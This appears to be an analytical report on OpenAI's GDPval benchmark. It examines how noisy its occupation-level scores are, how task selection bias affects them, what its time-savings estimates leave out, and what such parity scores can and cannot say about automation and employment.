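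Gizmodo calls these win-or-tie rates, but they may not be. Each occupation had 45 comparisons, and no whole number out of 45 rounds to 81% or 17%. The chart may count each tie as half a win, which can produce both figures, or a few comparisons may be missing.

### Whether the order has held

Most newer scores are not broken down by occupation. The ICLR slides by Patwardhan and colleagues update the overall result but not the results by occupation. Epoch AI describes the public leaderboard's metrics as aggregates, and Artificial Analysis gives each AI system one Elo rating for all 44 occupations.

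In the most useful newer breakdown, Zeinali and colleagues sorted the occupations into 13 groups and scored the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on all 220 published tasks. The table shows their win-or-tie rates, with 95% intervals, beside the launch results.

| Occupation | Claude Opus 4.1, human judges | Group that includes it | GLM 5.2, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter and rental clerks | 81% | Sales (8 occupations) | 55% (35–74%) |
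| Shipping clerks | 76% | Office and administrative (5) | 38% (16–62%) |
| Software developers | High, no figure | Computing (1) | 80% (40–100%) |
| Pharmacists | Low, no figure | Healthcare (3) | 28% (8–63%) |
| Industrial engineers | 17% | Engineering (2) | 69% (38–91%) |
| Film and video editors | 17% | Arts and media (5) | 46% (28–66%) |
| Audio and video technicians | 2% | Arts and media (5) | 46% (28–66%) |

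Software developers were near the top both times, and healthcare stayed low. Engineering, which covers industrial and mechanical engineers, seems to have risen a lot. Even if GLM 5.2 succeeded on all five mechanical engineering tasks, it must also have succeeded on at least two of the five industrial engineering tasks.

However, the two columns differ in the AI system, the judge and the way of averaging. Zeinali and colleagues give larger occupations more weight, so the healthcare figure mostly reflects registered nurses rather than pharmacists. They also warn that their intervals don't establish an order among the groups. Four groups contain only one occupation and have very few attempts. The 80% for software developers is four successes in five attempts, and the 40% for production supervisors is two in five.

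Occupations rank differently on a different kind of test. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) used an automated pipeline to turn material from regulators, licensing bodies and professional associations into questions about 116 occupations. AI systems scored highest in healthcare, at about 78%, compared with about 40% in office and administrative work. On the GDPval tasks, healthcare was GLM 5.2's worst group. Yet the two tests rank AI systems almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

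This suggests that the choice of tasks matters much less for ranking AI systems than for ranking occupations. The evidence is only tentative, because ORQA tests knowledge rather than finished work and averages about four questions per occupation.

### How much of the spread chance could produce

Suppose that an AI system's win rate varies between the possible tasks in an occupation with a standard deviation of 0.35. The average of five randomly chosen tasks then has a 95% interval of:

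±1.96 × 0.35 / √5 ≈ ±0.31

An occupation with a measured score of 50% could therefore have a true score anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

The 0.35 is an assumption, but the results of Zeinali and colleagues allow a rough check. Let p be GLM 5.2's chance of a win or tie on a particular brief. Two independent attempts at that brief get the same verdict with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). Zeinali and colleagues had the model do each brief four times, and the verdicts on the first two attempts matched for 77.7% of the briefs, so p(1 − p) averages about 0.11. The total variance of a single verdict is m(1 − m), where m is the overall win-or-tie rate. Their groups combine to give an m of about 0.58, which makes the total about 0.24. What remains is the variance of p from brief to brief:

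0.24 − 0.11 = 0.13, and √0.13 ≈ 0.36

Nine verdicts per task don't solve the problem, because all nine concern the same task. They average out disagreements between judges and differences between the AI system's three attempts, but not the luck of which five tasks the authors wrote. If a single verdict on a given task has a variance of 0.11, and all nine are independent, the interval becomes:

±1.96 × √(0.35²/5 + 0.11/45) ≈ ±0.32

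With a thousand judges it would still be ±0.31.

Noise this large can produce wide gaps between occupations near the two ends of a list of 44. Counter clerks and film editors are near those ends in the launch results. They are 64 points apart, which is more than the interval of about ±45 points for the difference between two occupations. But suppose every occupation had a true score of 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1's overall average, and only chance separated them. With a standard error of 16 points, the best of the 44 would on average score about 83%, the second best 76% and the worst 12%. The actual figures were 81%, 76% and 2%.

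Chance alone could therefore produce nearly all of the reported spread. A chart of 44 scores, each from five tasks, is very weak evidence about which occupations are easier for AI, though it would be surprising if they were all equally easy. The conclusion about chance depends on the figure of 0.35. If the true figure were 0.25, chance would typically produce a range of only about 20% to 75%, so some of the differences would have to be real. OpenAI could calculate the figure from its own records.

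Low scores for every AI system in an occupation are also weak evidence that the occupation itself is hard for AI. Every system did the same five tasks and was compared with the same human deliverables, so one hard task or one excellent professional would lower all their scores.

Sector scores are more reliable than occupation scores, since most sectors have 25 tasks and an interval of about ±14 points. But even if all nine sectors had the same true score, chance alone would put the best and worst about 20 points apart.

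### File type and task length

If some of the differences are real, file type may be one cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs, 48% on PowerPoint files and 50% on other formats. GPT-5's win rate was also lower on plain text (22%) than on Excel files (36%).

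The Decoder suggests that neat formatting leads judges to prefer a response even when its content is no better, and that plain text removes this advantage. That is plausible, since judges particularly liked Claude's layouts. But Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the other tasks. Professionals in those occupations may be better writers, or the task authors there may have chosen harder tasks.

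File type can't explain much of the spread. Claude's results on every file type except plain text are within five points of one another, so an occupation that produced a mix of PDFs and spreadsheets should have scored close to 50%. For file type alone to bring industrial engineers down to 17%, nearly all their deliverables would have to be plain text, which seems unlikely for a job that involves so many drawings and calculations.

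The types of files an AI system can open better explain the results in some occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues list audio and video among the inputs that Claude Opus 4.1 didn't support. GPT-5 couldn't take audio files directly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted both audio and video. A system that can't process a recording is at a disadvantage in sound and film work. This is a difference in ability, but a software update could remove it, so it is weak evidence about whether the work is inherently hard for AI.

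The need to work with audio doesn't fully explain Claude's 2% score for audio and video technicians. One of the occupation's five tasks is a stage plot for a touring band, which involves no audio. A score of 2% means at most one win or two ties in 45 comparisons, so Claude must have lost at least seven of the nine comparisons on the stage plot, assuming that judges made all 45.

Task length may matter too, because win rates at launch fell as tasks got longer. Tasks in the gold subset take from half an hour to 100 hours. If task authors in one occupation chose work that takes an afternoon and those in another chose work that takes a week, the first occupation would probably score higher even if AI were equally good at both occupations' work.

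But length doesn't explain the newer order. In the results of Zeinali and colleagues, GLM 5.2 saved about 5.7 hours for each engineering task on which it won or tied, compared with 1.3 hours in sales and 0.9 in law. It succeeded more often in engineering than in either of the others, although its successes there replaced much longer work. (The tasks it lost may have been longer still.)

Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* attributes the differences to the work itself, arguing that AI systems did well where a brief could include all the context, and less well in occupations that depend on building relationships or working out what a client really wants. This may be true of the jobs, but it doesn't explain the scores well, because every GDPval brief is supposed to be self-contained and no task required an AI system to build a relationship over several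 years.

### What the authors chose to write

Transformer also points out that two people in the same occupation can disagree about which tasks are typical. A recreation worker who runs a camp might choose tasks about activities and equipment rentals, while one at a city community center might choose facility schedules and paperwork. Both would be right about their own jobs. If AI systems are better at paperwork, the score for recreation workers depends on which of them OpenAI recruited.

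Among the named occupations, launch scores seem, if anything, higher where writing and records make up less of the job, although one might expect the reverse. The table compares these scores with the digital scores that OpenAI used to choose occupations.

| Occupation | Claude Opus 4.1's score | Digital score |
|---|---|---|
| Counter and rental clerks | 81% | 0.64 |
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | 76% | 0.73 |
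| Industrial engineers | 17% | 0.93 |
| Film and video editors | 17% | 1.00 |
| Audio and video technicians | 2% | 0.79 |

Recreation workers have the lowest digital score of all 44 occupations, and counter clerks have the second lowest. GLM 5.2 got its best result, 96%, on the group made up of recreation workers and concierges. Results were also good for software developers, whose digital score is 1.00, so good results aren't limited to occupations with low scores. Five occupations from the ends of a noisy list can't establish a general link between digital score and results.

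A job with little paperwork could still get a high score. For example, half of the ten counter clerk duties that GPT-4o labeled as digital consist of talking to customers.

| Kind of duty | Example | Share of O*NET weight |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a written record | Preparing rental forms | 32% |
| Talking to customers | Explaining rental fees | 32% |
| Labeled manual | Inspecting and adjusting rental items | 36% |

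Since GDPval excludes the other two kinds, a rental clerk writing tasks for it had to choose mainly from the first row or turn a conversation into a document, such as a printed guide to the fees. Forms, charges and records also seem to be the easiest parts of the job for an AI system. The 81% may be accurate for that third of the duties, but it is almost no evidence about the rest.

Film editors, by contrast, mainly produce files, so task authors could write tasks close to the center of their work, and the AI system had to match professionals at the skill they are paid for. If this explanation is right, the 17% score reflects AI performance in film editing more accurately than the 81% score does in clerical work, and task selection bias is largest in some of the occupations with the highest scores.

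This won't hold everywhere, as the stage plot shows. A touring technician presumably spends most of the day setting up equipment and mixing sound. The task author chose a document peripheral to that work, as the clerks' task authors probably had to, but Claude still lost.

### Why author and occupation are entangled

A simple model treats the AI system's score on each task as a sum:

task score = overall average + occupation effect + author effect + task effect

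The goal is to measure the occupation effect. The author effect includes everything specific to one task author, such as their preference for certain assignments, the completeness of their briefs and the quality of the human deliverables they make. A careless author makes the AI system look good across all their tasks.

Nothing in OpenAI's procedure suggests that anyone wrote tasks for more than one occupation. If each occupation has its own authors, the scores alone can't separate an occupation's effect from its authors' effects. For example, raising the clerks' occupation effect by ten points and lowering all of their author effects by ten would leave every predicted score the same. Having many authors per occupation reduces this problem, because their individual effects average out. But OpenAI guaranteed only five qualified professionals per occupation, and the five tasks for each occupation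 in the gold subset could come from fewer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 0.35 consists of a spread of 0.18 between authors and 0.30 between tasks by the same author. Ignoring noise from judges, the interval for one occupation is then:

±1.96 × √(0.18²/number of authors + 0.30²/number of tasks)

| Authors | Tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | ±0.44 |
| 5 | 5 | ±0.31 |
| 5 | 30 | ±0.19 |
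| 30 | 30 | ±0.13 |
| 30 | 120 | ±0.08 |

The earlier figure of ±0.31 is therefore the best case for the gold subset, in which five different people wrote the five tasks. Collecting more tasks from the same five authors narrows the interval at first, but never below ±0.16.

Outsiders can't estimate how much a task's author affects its score, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed information from the published tasks that could identify who wrote them. This was a reasonable way to protect the authors' privacy, but an anonymous code for each author would have protected it almost as well and let anyone check whether tasks by the same person tend to get similar scores.

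### A design that could separate them

The most important change would be to recruit more authors, perhaps 30 per occupation, from different employers and specialties. Each would contribute a few tasks drawn at random from a work log, such as a calendar, a ticketing system or a folder of sent files, instead of choosing from memory. The researchers would record every draw that couldn't become a task. Logs don't include unrecorded conversations, but the researchers could at least see how much of the recorded work the tasks represent.

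Someone other than the task author should make the human deliverable. Otherwise, an author who chooses easy tasks and an author who does poor work look the same in the results. Two professionals could complete the same sample of briefs, so that judges could also compare one human deliverable with another.

Some authors should write tasks for two occupations they have worked in. Many nurse practitioners have worked as registered nurses, for example, and many sales managers used to be sales representatives. If an AI system does better on the tasks these people write for one job than on those they write for the other, their general writing habits can't be the reason.

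A multilevel model, which estimates variation at several levels at once, could then analyze the verdicts:

log-odds that a judge prefers the AI deliverable = average + occupation + author + task + judge

A statistical model could treat the author, task and judge effects as random draws from larger populations and estimate how much of the variation comes from each. If the differences between occupations nearly disappeared once the model accounted for authors, the original ranking would have mostly reflected who wrote the tasks.

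Weighting the tasks so that their lengths and formats match those in the work logs is better than automatically adjusting for task length and file type. If engineering projects really do take longer than clerical ones, adjusting for length removes part of a true difference between the occupations.

The full design, with 120 tasks in each of 44 occupations, would need 5,280 tasks, four times as many as GDPval has. At the current average value of $391 per task, one human deliverable for each would take about $2.1 million of labor. Covering only six occupations would cost about $280,000 at that rate, and would be enough to find out whether clerks' work is easier for AI than film editing.

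OpenAI could also learn more from the tasks it already has by making one comparison on each of the 1,320 tasks in the full set. This would take a third fewer comparisons per AI system than the 1,980 it now pays for on 220 tasks, though each might take longer because judges would always be reading a new brief. Under the same assumptions, with five authors per occupation, the interval for one occupation would narrow from about ±0.32 to ±0.22.

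## What parity scores can and cannot say about automation

Even a precise score for every occupation wouldn't show how much of the work AI could take over. Patwardhan and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that people could use GDPval to make "premature claims about job replacement", and they say employers shouldn't base hiring, firing or pay on it. But they also present the test as an early indicator. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so adoption figures arrive late, and a test of ability might show earlier what is coming.

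Several other things have to be true before an AI system that wins on written tasks can do the job. GDPval provides evidence on only some of them.

| Condition | Evidence from GDPval |
|---|---|
| AI also does well on the work that no brief covers | None |
| AI can find the context that a brief would have supplied | GPT-5 did worse with shortened briefs |
| Checking AI's work takes less time than it saves | Times that judges took to review deliverables |
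| AI's worst errors don't cost more than it saves | Severity ratings for GPT-5's losses |
| Employers adopt AI and reorganize work around it | None |

The low scores on Epoch AI's own tasks and the Remote Labor Index suggest that finding context and working with other kinds of files can be serious obstacles, but the other conditions need separate evidence.

### How far the uncovered work could move the score

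Suppose that a test's tasks cover a share c of the work and that an AI system scores w on that share. Nobody has measured its score on the rest, but that score can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1. The score on all the work must therefore lie between these two values:

lowest possible score = c × w

highest possible score = c × w + (1 − c)

GDPval's gold subset touches about 14% of the O\*NET tasks in its occupations, and Claude Opus 4.1 had a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Its rate on all the tasks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, depending on how it does on the other 86%.

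A higher score barely helps, because the range of possible win-or-tie rates on the whole job is always 1 − c wide, where c is the share of the work that the tasks cover. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% gives a range of 12% to 98%, and even a perfect score would guarantee only 14%. For GPT-5.5's score to guarantee at least 50%, the tasks would have to cover 59% of the work.

The 14% is a share of O\*NET tasks, not of hours or wages. If the covered tasks took up 40% of working hours, GPT-5.5's range would be 34% to 94% of all working hours. If they took up 5%, the range would be 4% to 99%. The calculation also assumes, in the test's favor, that one brief represents a whole O\*NET task.

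One might reasonably assume that AI's win-or-tie rate on the work GDPval leaves out is between 20% and 80%, since nobody seriously believes it fails at all of that work or succeeds at all of it. That would put GPT-5.5's overall rate between 29% and 81%, but most of that range comes from the assumption rather than the test.

If OpenAI randomly sampled 100 pieces of the work its test doesn't cover and had judges compare the AI's results with a professional's, the margin of error for that work would be about 10 points either way. This would narrow the range for the whole job from 86 points to about 17. But some of the 100 would be phone calls or decisions, which judges can't compare as a pair of files.

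### When checking takes longer than it saves

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate how much time AI could save on the tasks in the test. They imagine a professional who lets an AI system try a task, checks the result, and does the whole task unaided if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the AI system takes, R is the time needed to check its work, H is the time the professional would take without AI, and w is the chance that the AI deliverable is good enough. In the gold subset, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and had a w of 0.39, so:

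expected time = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 produced its deliverables 90 times as fast as people did, but checking and redoing the work leaves the professional only 1.12 times as fast, a saving of 44 minutes.

AI saves time only if M + R + (1 − w) × H is less than H. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

w > (M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404 ≈ 0.28

The professional would be faster without AI if the model's win rate were below about 28%. Using GPT-4o, which has a win rate of 12.5%, would lengthen the average task to 464 minutes.

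Task selection bias can therefore turn an expected time saving into a loss when the true win rate is near the break-even point. Suppose GPT-5 reaches 39% on tasks that are easy to put in writing, but only 20% on a job's context-heavy work. A manager who applied the 39% to everything would expect to save 44 minutes on each context-heavy task. The formula with w = 0.20 gives 437 minutes, a loss of 33 minutes. Context-heavy work may also take longer to check, because the reviewer needs the context too, and that would raise the break-even point.

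Workers can protect themselves from an overstated average win rate by learning which tasks suit AI. Suppose an AI system has a win rate of 60% on half of someone's tasks and 10% on the other half. Trying AI on every task saves an average of 28 minutes per task. Using it only on the suitable half saves 64 minutes per task, averaged over all the tasks. An overstated average therefore does less harm to an experienced user than to a manager who plans staff numbers from a chart.

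### The same calculation with newer scores

Newer systems are well past the break-even point, at least on written tasks. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking completed GDPval tasks more than 11 times as fast as professionals, so M is at most 37 minutes. The table uses that maximum and assumes the same value for GPT-5.5.

| AI system | w | M | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
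| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1 min | 464 min | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 min | 360 min | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 37 min | 263 min | 1.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 37 min | 207 min | 1.95 |

With GPT-5.5, checking takes up more than half of the remaining time. A system that always matched the professional would still give only a 2.8-fold speed-up if someone spent 109 minutes checking each deliverable. Further gains in win rate matter less and less, and the most helpful improvement would be work that people can check quickly or trust without checking.

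The table counts ties as successes. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as how often judges rate the AI deliverable better, but their 39.0% for GPT-5 is closer to the 38.8% win-or-tie rate that OpenAI published later than to its 35.5% rate for clear wins. Counting ties seems right for this purpose, because nobody needs to redo a report that is as good as their own. The choice matters more for GPT-5.2 Thinking, whose speed-up falls from 1.53 to 1.16 if only clear wins count.

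Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a professional who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. For GPT-5, this raises the speed-up from 1.12 to 1.39, but the higher figure holds only if every attempt at every task has the same 39% chance of success. If the AI system failed because the brief left out a fact, it will probably fail again, and each attempt takes another 109 minutes to check. Patwardhan and colleagues expect later attempts to go better, because the professional would correct the prompt and get faster at reviewing. They may be right when the professional can see what was missing.

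### What the savings estimate leaves out

A judge in GDPval compares the AI system's deliverable with the professional's. At work, the professional's version doesn't exist yet, so the reviewer has to decide whether the AI deliverable is good enough without a comparison. Some reviewers will accept bad work and others will redo good work, and the formula doesn't account for either mistake.

It may also be too strict. Experts rated about half of GPT-5's losing deliverables as usable, and only 29% as bad or catastrophic. A professional who redid just that 29% would need about 185 minutes per task, a speed-up of 2.2, but the work would be somewhat weaker. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that they don't count the time supervisors often spend reviewing human work.

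GDPval acknowledges that its savings estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. In a dollar version of its formula, where the average task costs $361 of a professional's time and each review costs $86, using GPT-5 saves about $54 per task. At most about 2% of GPT-5's deliverables were catastrophic. At that rate, if reviewers missed one in four of the catastrophic ones, one task in 200 would end in serious harm, and an average loss of about $11,000 per failure would cancel the savings. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more, though a badly worded reply to a customer might cost much less.

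The time data from Zeinali and colleagues avoid some of these assumptions. They recorded how long experts took on GDPval tasks with and without AI, including writing prompts, waiting, checking and correcting. Experts who used AI took about 23% less time on average, a speed-up of 1.3. This is better evidence than the formula because it comes from people doing the work, although the tasks were still self-contained.

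Their estimate for an AI system working alone depends heavily on whether a person has to check its work. They calculate that GLM 5.2 saves 1.64 hours (98 minutes) of expert time per task. They credit the expert's full time whenever the AI deliverable wins or ties, and subtract the time the system took, but not any time for a person to check the result. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per review, checking would cancel the whole saving, though this comparison is rough because the two averages weight tasks differently.

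Saving time on written tasks also speeds up only part of a job. If self-contained tasks take up 40% of someone's hours and AI makes them 1.95 times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.24 times as fast. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the average ChatGPT Enterprise user reports saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day. The formula gives a saving of 35% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on GDPval tasks. People aren't very good at estimating their own time savings, and these users were mostly describing older models, but the lower reported figure is consistent with AI helping with only part of the day.

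### Whether GDPval gains predict how much people use AI

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, is the most direct test so far of GDPval as a predictor. They studied business customers' use of OpenAI's most capable reasoning models around the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. For 19 types of department, such as engineering, sales and administration, they compared how much GPT-5.6 improved on GDPval with how fast the frontier models' share of usage grew.

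Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that departments with larger GDPval gains tended to have faster growth, with a correlation of 0.34. Differences in GDPval gains therefore account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments (0.34² ≈ 0.12). Mokski and Sarkar conclude that benchmarks may help forecast usage but "do not fully account for all of the factors" behind it.

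With only 19 departments, it is uncertain whether GDPval gains and usage are linked at all. If the departments are independent, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The same correlation would need roughly 34 departments to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

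The true correlation could also be stronger than 0.34. If OpenAI used the gold subset, its 220 briefs average fewer than 12 per department. Scores based on so few briefs contain more random error, which usually weakens a correlation. Comparing gains instead of levels was a good choice because it removes lasting differences between departments, such as engineers' general enthusiasm for new tools.

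OpenAI sells the models and built the test, so it would benefit if GDPval predicted demand. But it published a weak correlation with a reasonable caveat, so it is hard to accuse the researchers of overselling the result. A more serious problem is that outsiders can't repeat the analysis. OpenAI evidently has GDPval results for GPT-5.6 that are detailed enough to match to departments, although it published no win-or-tie rate when it released the model. Those results would be useful for much more than this study.

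Even a strong correlation with usage would be weak evidence about automation, because usage doesn't measure how much work is automated. Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests per active business user rose 3.5-fold for frontier models and 1.4-fold for all models, so the frontier models' share grew about 2.5-fold. Much of the growth in frontier requests probably came from people choosing a stronger model for requests they would have made anyway, which could improve their work without replacing any of it. A worker who asks five times for a usable spreadsheet also makes more requests than one who gets it on the first attempt.

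Delegation is somewhat closer to automation. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that agentic use, in which AI works through a task with tools, produced 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens (the chunks of text a model writes) in June 2026. But long tasks use far more tokens than short questions, so agentic use could be a much smaller share of requests. A company can also delegate many tasks to AI without reducing its staff, if it never had time for those tasks before.

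### Productivity, hiring and wages

Other attempts to connect test scores with economic outcomes have the same weakness. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) describes an estimate, across several leading AI companies, that a 10-point gain in model intelligence now goes with a 20% rise in traffic from developers, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. A forecast based on the older relationship would have predicted more than three times the actual growth, even if it had used the correct future scores.

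The choice of tests can greatly affect economic estimates even if it barely affects how AI systems rank. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used benchmark scores to adjust AI prices for quality and estimated that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training, barely changed the ranking of models but changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year. GDPval could similarly rank AI systems correctly while badly misstating how much work they can do.

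None of these studies links scores to hiring or wages. Zeinali and colleagues calculate a dollar value for AI's output by multiplying experts' hours by median wages, but this shows what the work would have cost, not changes in pay. They say their results still need to be tested beyond the benchmark.

A study could compare the 44 occupations' scores with later changes in job advertisements, but the scores are probably too noisy for this to work well. A score from five tasks has a chance error of about 16 points. If the occupations' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a true correlation of 0.6 between win rates and hiring would appear as about 0.32. A weak result could therefore mean that AI ability has little effect on hiring, or that five tasks per occupation are too few.

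### An earlier attempt to predict automation

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked a question very similar to the one behind GDPval. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether the tasks of 70 occupations could be "sufficiently specified" for computer-controlled equipment to perform them, given enough data. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using O\*NET ratings of skills such as originality, negotiation and finger dexterity, and applied it to 702 occupations. The occupations it rated at least 70% likely to be automatable accounted for 47% of US employment.

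Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn challenged this figure in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). Using a survey in which workers described their own tasks, they found that 9% of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. People with the same occupation often do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of those clerks could do their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact.

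Frey and Osborne's question made it easy to treat an occupation as automatable once its typical tasks could be specified. Treating an 81% score for rental clerks as a measure of the whole occupation repeats that mistake. The evidence about the tasks is now better, but evidence about the rest of the job is still lacking.

Neither estimate has been properly tested, because both concern what technology could do, not what employers would do with it. Frey and Osborne suggested that automation might take a decade or two. US payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025, so nothing close to 47% of employment disappeared in the first 12 years. The 9% figure looks closer to what happened, but Arntz and colleagues didn't forecast job losses either.

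The ranking of occupations by automation risk has a mixed record. A 2021 OECD study by Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez found that between 2012 and 2019 employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. This is consistent with the risk ratings being partly informative, though other changes in the economy could have contributed. But Frey and Osborne gave accountants a 94% probability of automation, and software developers and lawyers about 4% each. AI now writes a great deal of software, and developers were near the top of both sets of GDPval results.

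Frey and Osborne, who estimated that 47% of jobs were at high risk of automation, treated creative and social intelligence as among the main obstacles to it. AI systems have since learned to write and program from examples, without anyone specifying how. Arntz and colleagues estimated only 9%, but they built on Frey and Osborne's ratings and so made much the same assumptions about what would be hard to automate. Parity scores improve on both studies by measuring AI's abilities instead of relying on experts' guesses. They don't show how to get from tasks to jobs, and the two estimates diverged because the studies handled that step differently.

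### Training on the format of the test

Scores on written tasks could become less informative about the rest of the job as developers train on similar tasks, even if nobody cheats by training on GDPval's own briefs. Tasks that provide a request and a few files and ask for a finished document suit training as well as testing, because developers can produce them in large numbers and use an automated judge to grade the results.

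Zeng and colleagues built 112,686 tasks, the largest of the six collections they compare. The other five contain about 62,000 tasks in total, and most date from the same wave of work on professional AI agents. Companies also sell such tasks. Appen's *GDPVal Tasks* advertises 600 "GDPval-style" tasks written by experts, with more than 1,000 expected by the end of the month. Appen describes them as evaluation tasks, but a developer could just as easily train on them.

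Training on tasks repaired with Zeng and colleagues' method may leave out the skills of noticing and obtaining missing information. In one example, a business has to choose a supplier of shipping cartons, but the files don't include Supplier C's freight charge. One AI system tries the task and reports the gap, and another adds the missing charge of 15 cents per carton. A model later trained on the task practices comparing suppliers, but in a real purchasing department, somebody would also have had to notice that the charge was missing and call Supplier C.

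The formula for task selection bias shows what happens if training helps mostly with written work. In the invented job from the beginning, suppose that training raises the AI system's win rate from 0.7 to 0.9 on easily specified work, but only from 0.3 to 0.35 on context-heavy work:

| | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 0.66 | 0.845 | 0.185 |
| True average | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
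| Bias | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.075 |

The AI system has improved, but about two-fifths of the rise in its score is additional bias, even though the task authors haven't changed their habits.

It is hard to say how much of this has happened. The models that Zeng and colleagues trained also improved on JobBench and two other tests of professional work, so they weren't just learning GDPval's quirks. But all four tests give an AI system a written assignment to complete. Changing which stronger AI system the models imitated, while keeping the tasks the same, made a difference of 235 Elo points, so part of what they learned may have been general competence that would also help with less tidy work.

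Developers also have reason to train for messier work, because customers want it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it told users they could hand over a "messy, multi-part task" and rely on the model to deal with ambiguity. To find out whether ability on unwritten work is keeping up with GDPval scores, somebody would have to repeat a test such as Epoch AI's staff tasks, with the same tasks and standards, each time those scores rise.

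### Reasons to expect more automation than the caveats suggest

People who point to the limits of a test have often underestimated AI. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, participants estimated the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, put it at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

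GDPval produced a similar surprise in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 70.9%. Patwardhan and colleagues had described the scores of OpenAI's models as rising roughly in a straight line. The rise was a little under two points a month from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and extending that line gives about 46% for December 2025. Some of the jump came from tools that GPT-5 lacked, but GPT-5.2's users had those tools too.

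This record of forecasts that underestimated what AI could do is a good reason not to assume that its current weakness at finding context will last. It is a weaker reason to expect rapid job losses, because the best-known estimate of how many jobs were at risk looks much too high so far. Forecasts could continue to underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate job losses if employers are slow to use those abilities.

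A stronger objection is that employers can change the work to suit AI. Task selection bias depends on how much of a job people have written down, and that can change. OpenAI's finance team used Codex, the company's AI agent, to review 24,771 tax forms (71,637 pages), and OpenAI says the team finished two weeks sooner than the year before. GDPval's rules exclude tasks that involve personal data, but the team redesigned this one to keep personal information out. OpenAI's communications staff built a scoring system for speaking requests so that AI could handle the low-risk ones while people reviewed the rest.

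The savings formula can show when this kind of reorganization is worthwhile. Suppose that somebody has to spend B minutes writing a brief before AI can do the task. The effort pays off if:

B < w × H − M − R

The right-hand side is 44 minutes for GPT-5 and, with the same assumptions as before, 197 minutes for GPT-5.5. Spending two hours explaining a seven-hour task would have wasted time in August 2025 but would save more than an hour now. A brief that a team can reuse every month is worth even more effort. These estimates assume that writing the brief raises AI's win rate to its level on GDPval tasks, and that the person writing it already knows what to include.

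If so, the share of work that is easy to put in writing should grow as AI improves, and GDPval's tasks will become more typical of the work people give to AI. Critics who assume the present mix of work is permanent would then underestimate how much AI can take on. But people still write the briefs and check the results, and GDPval leaves that work out. At the golf club in Hawaii, an AI system could write the booking procedure from a good brief, but somebody would first have to notice that staff needed a procedure, unless the club also gave AI access to its booking records and asked it to look for problems.
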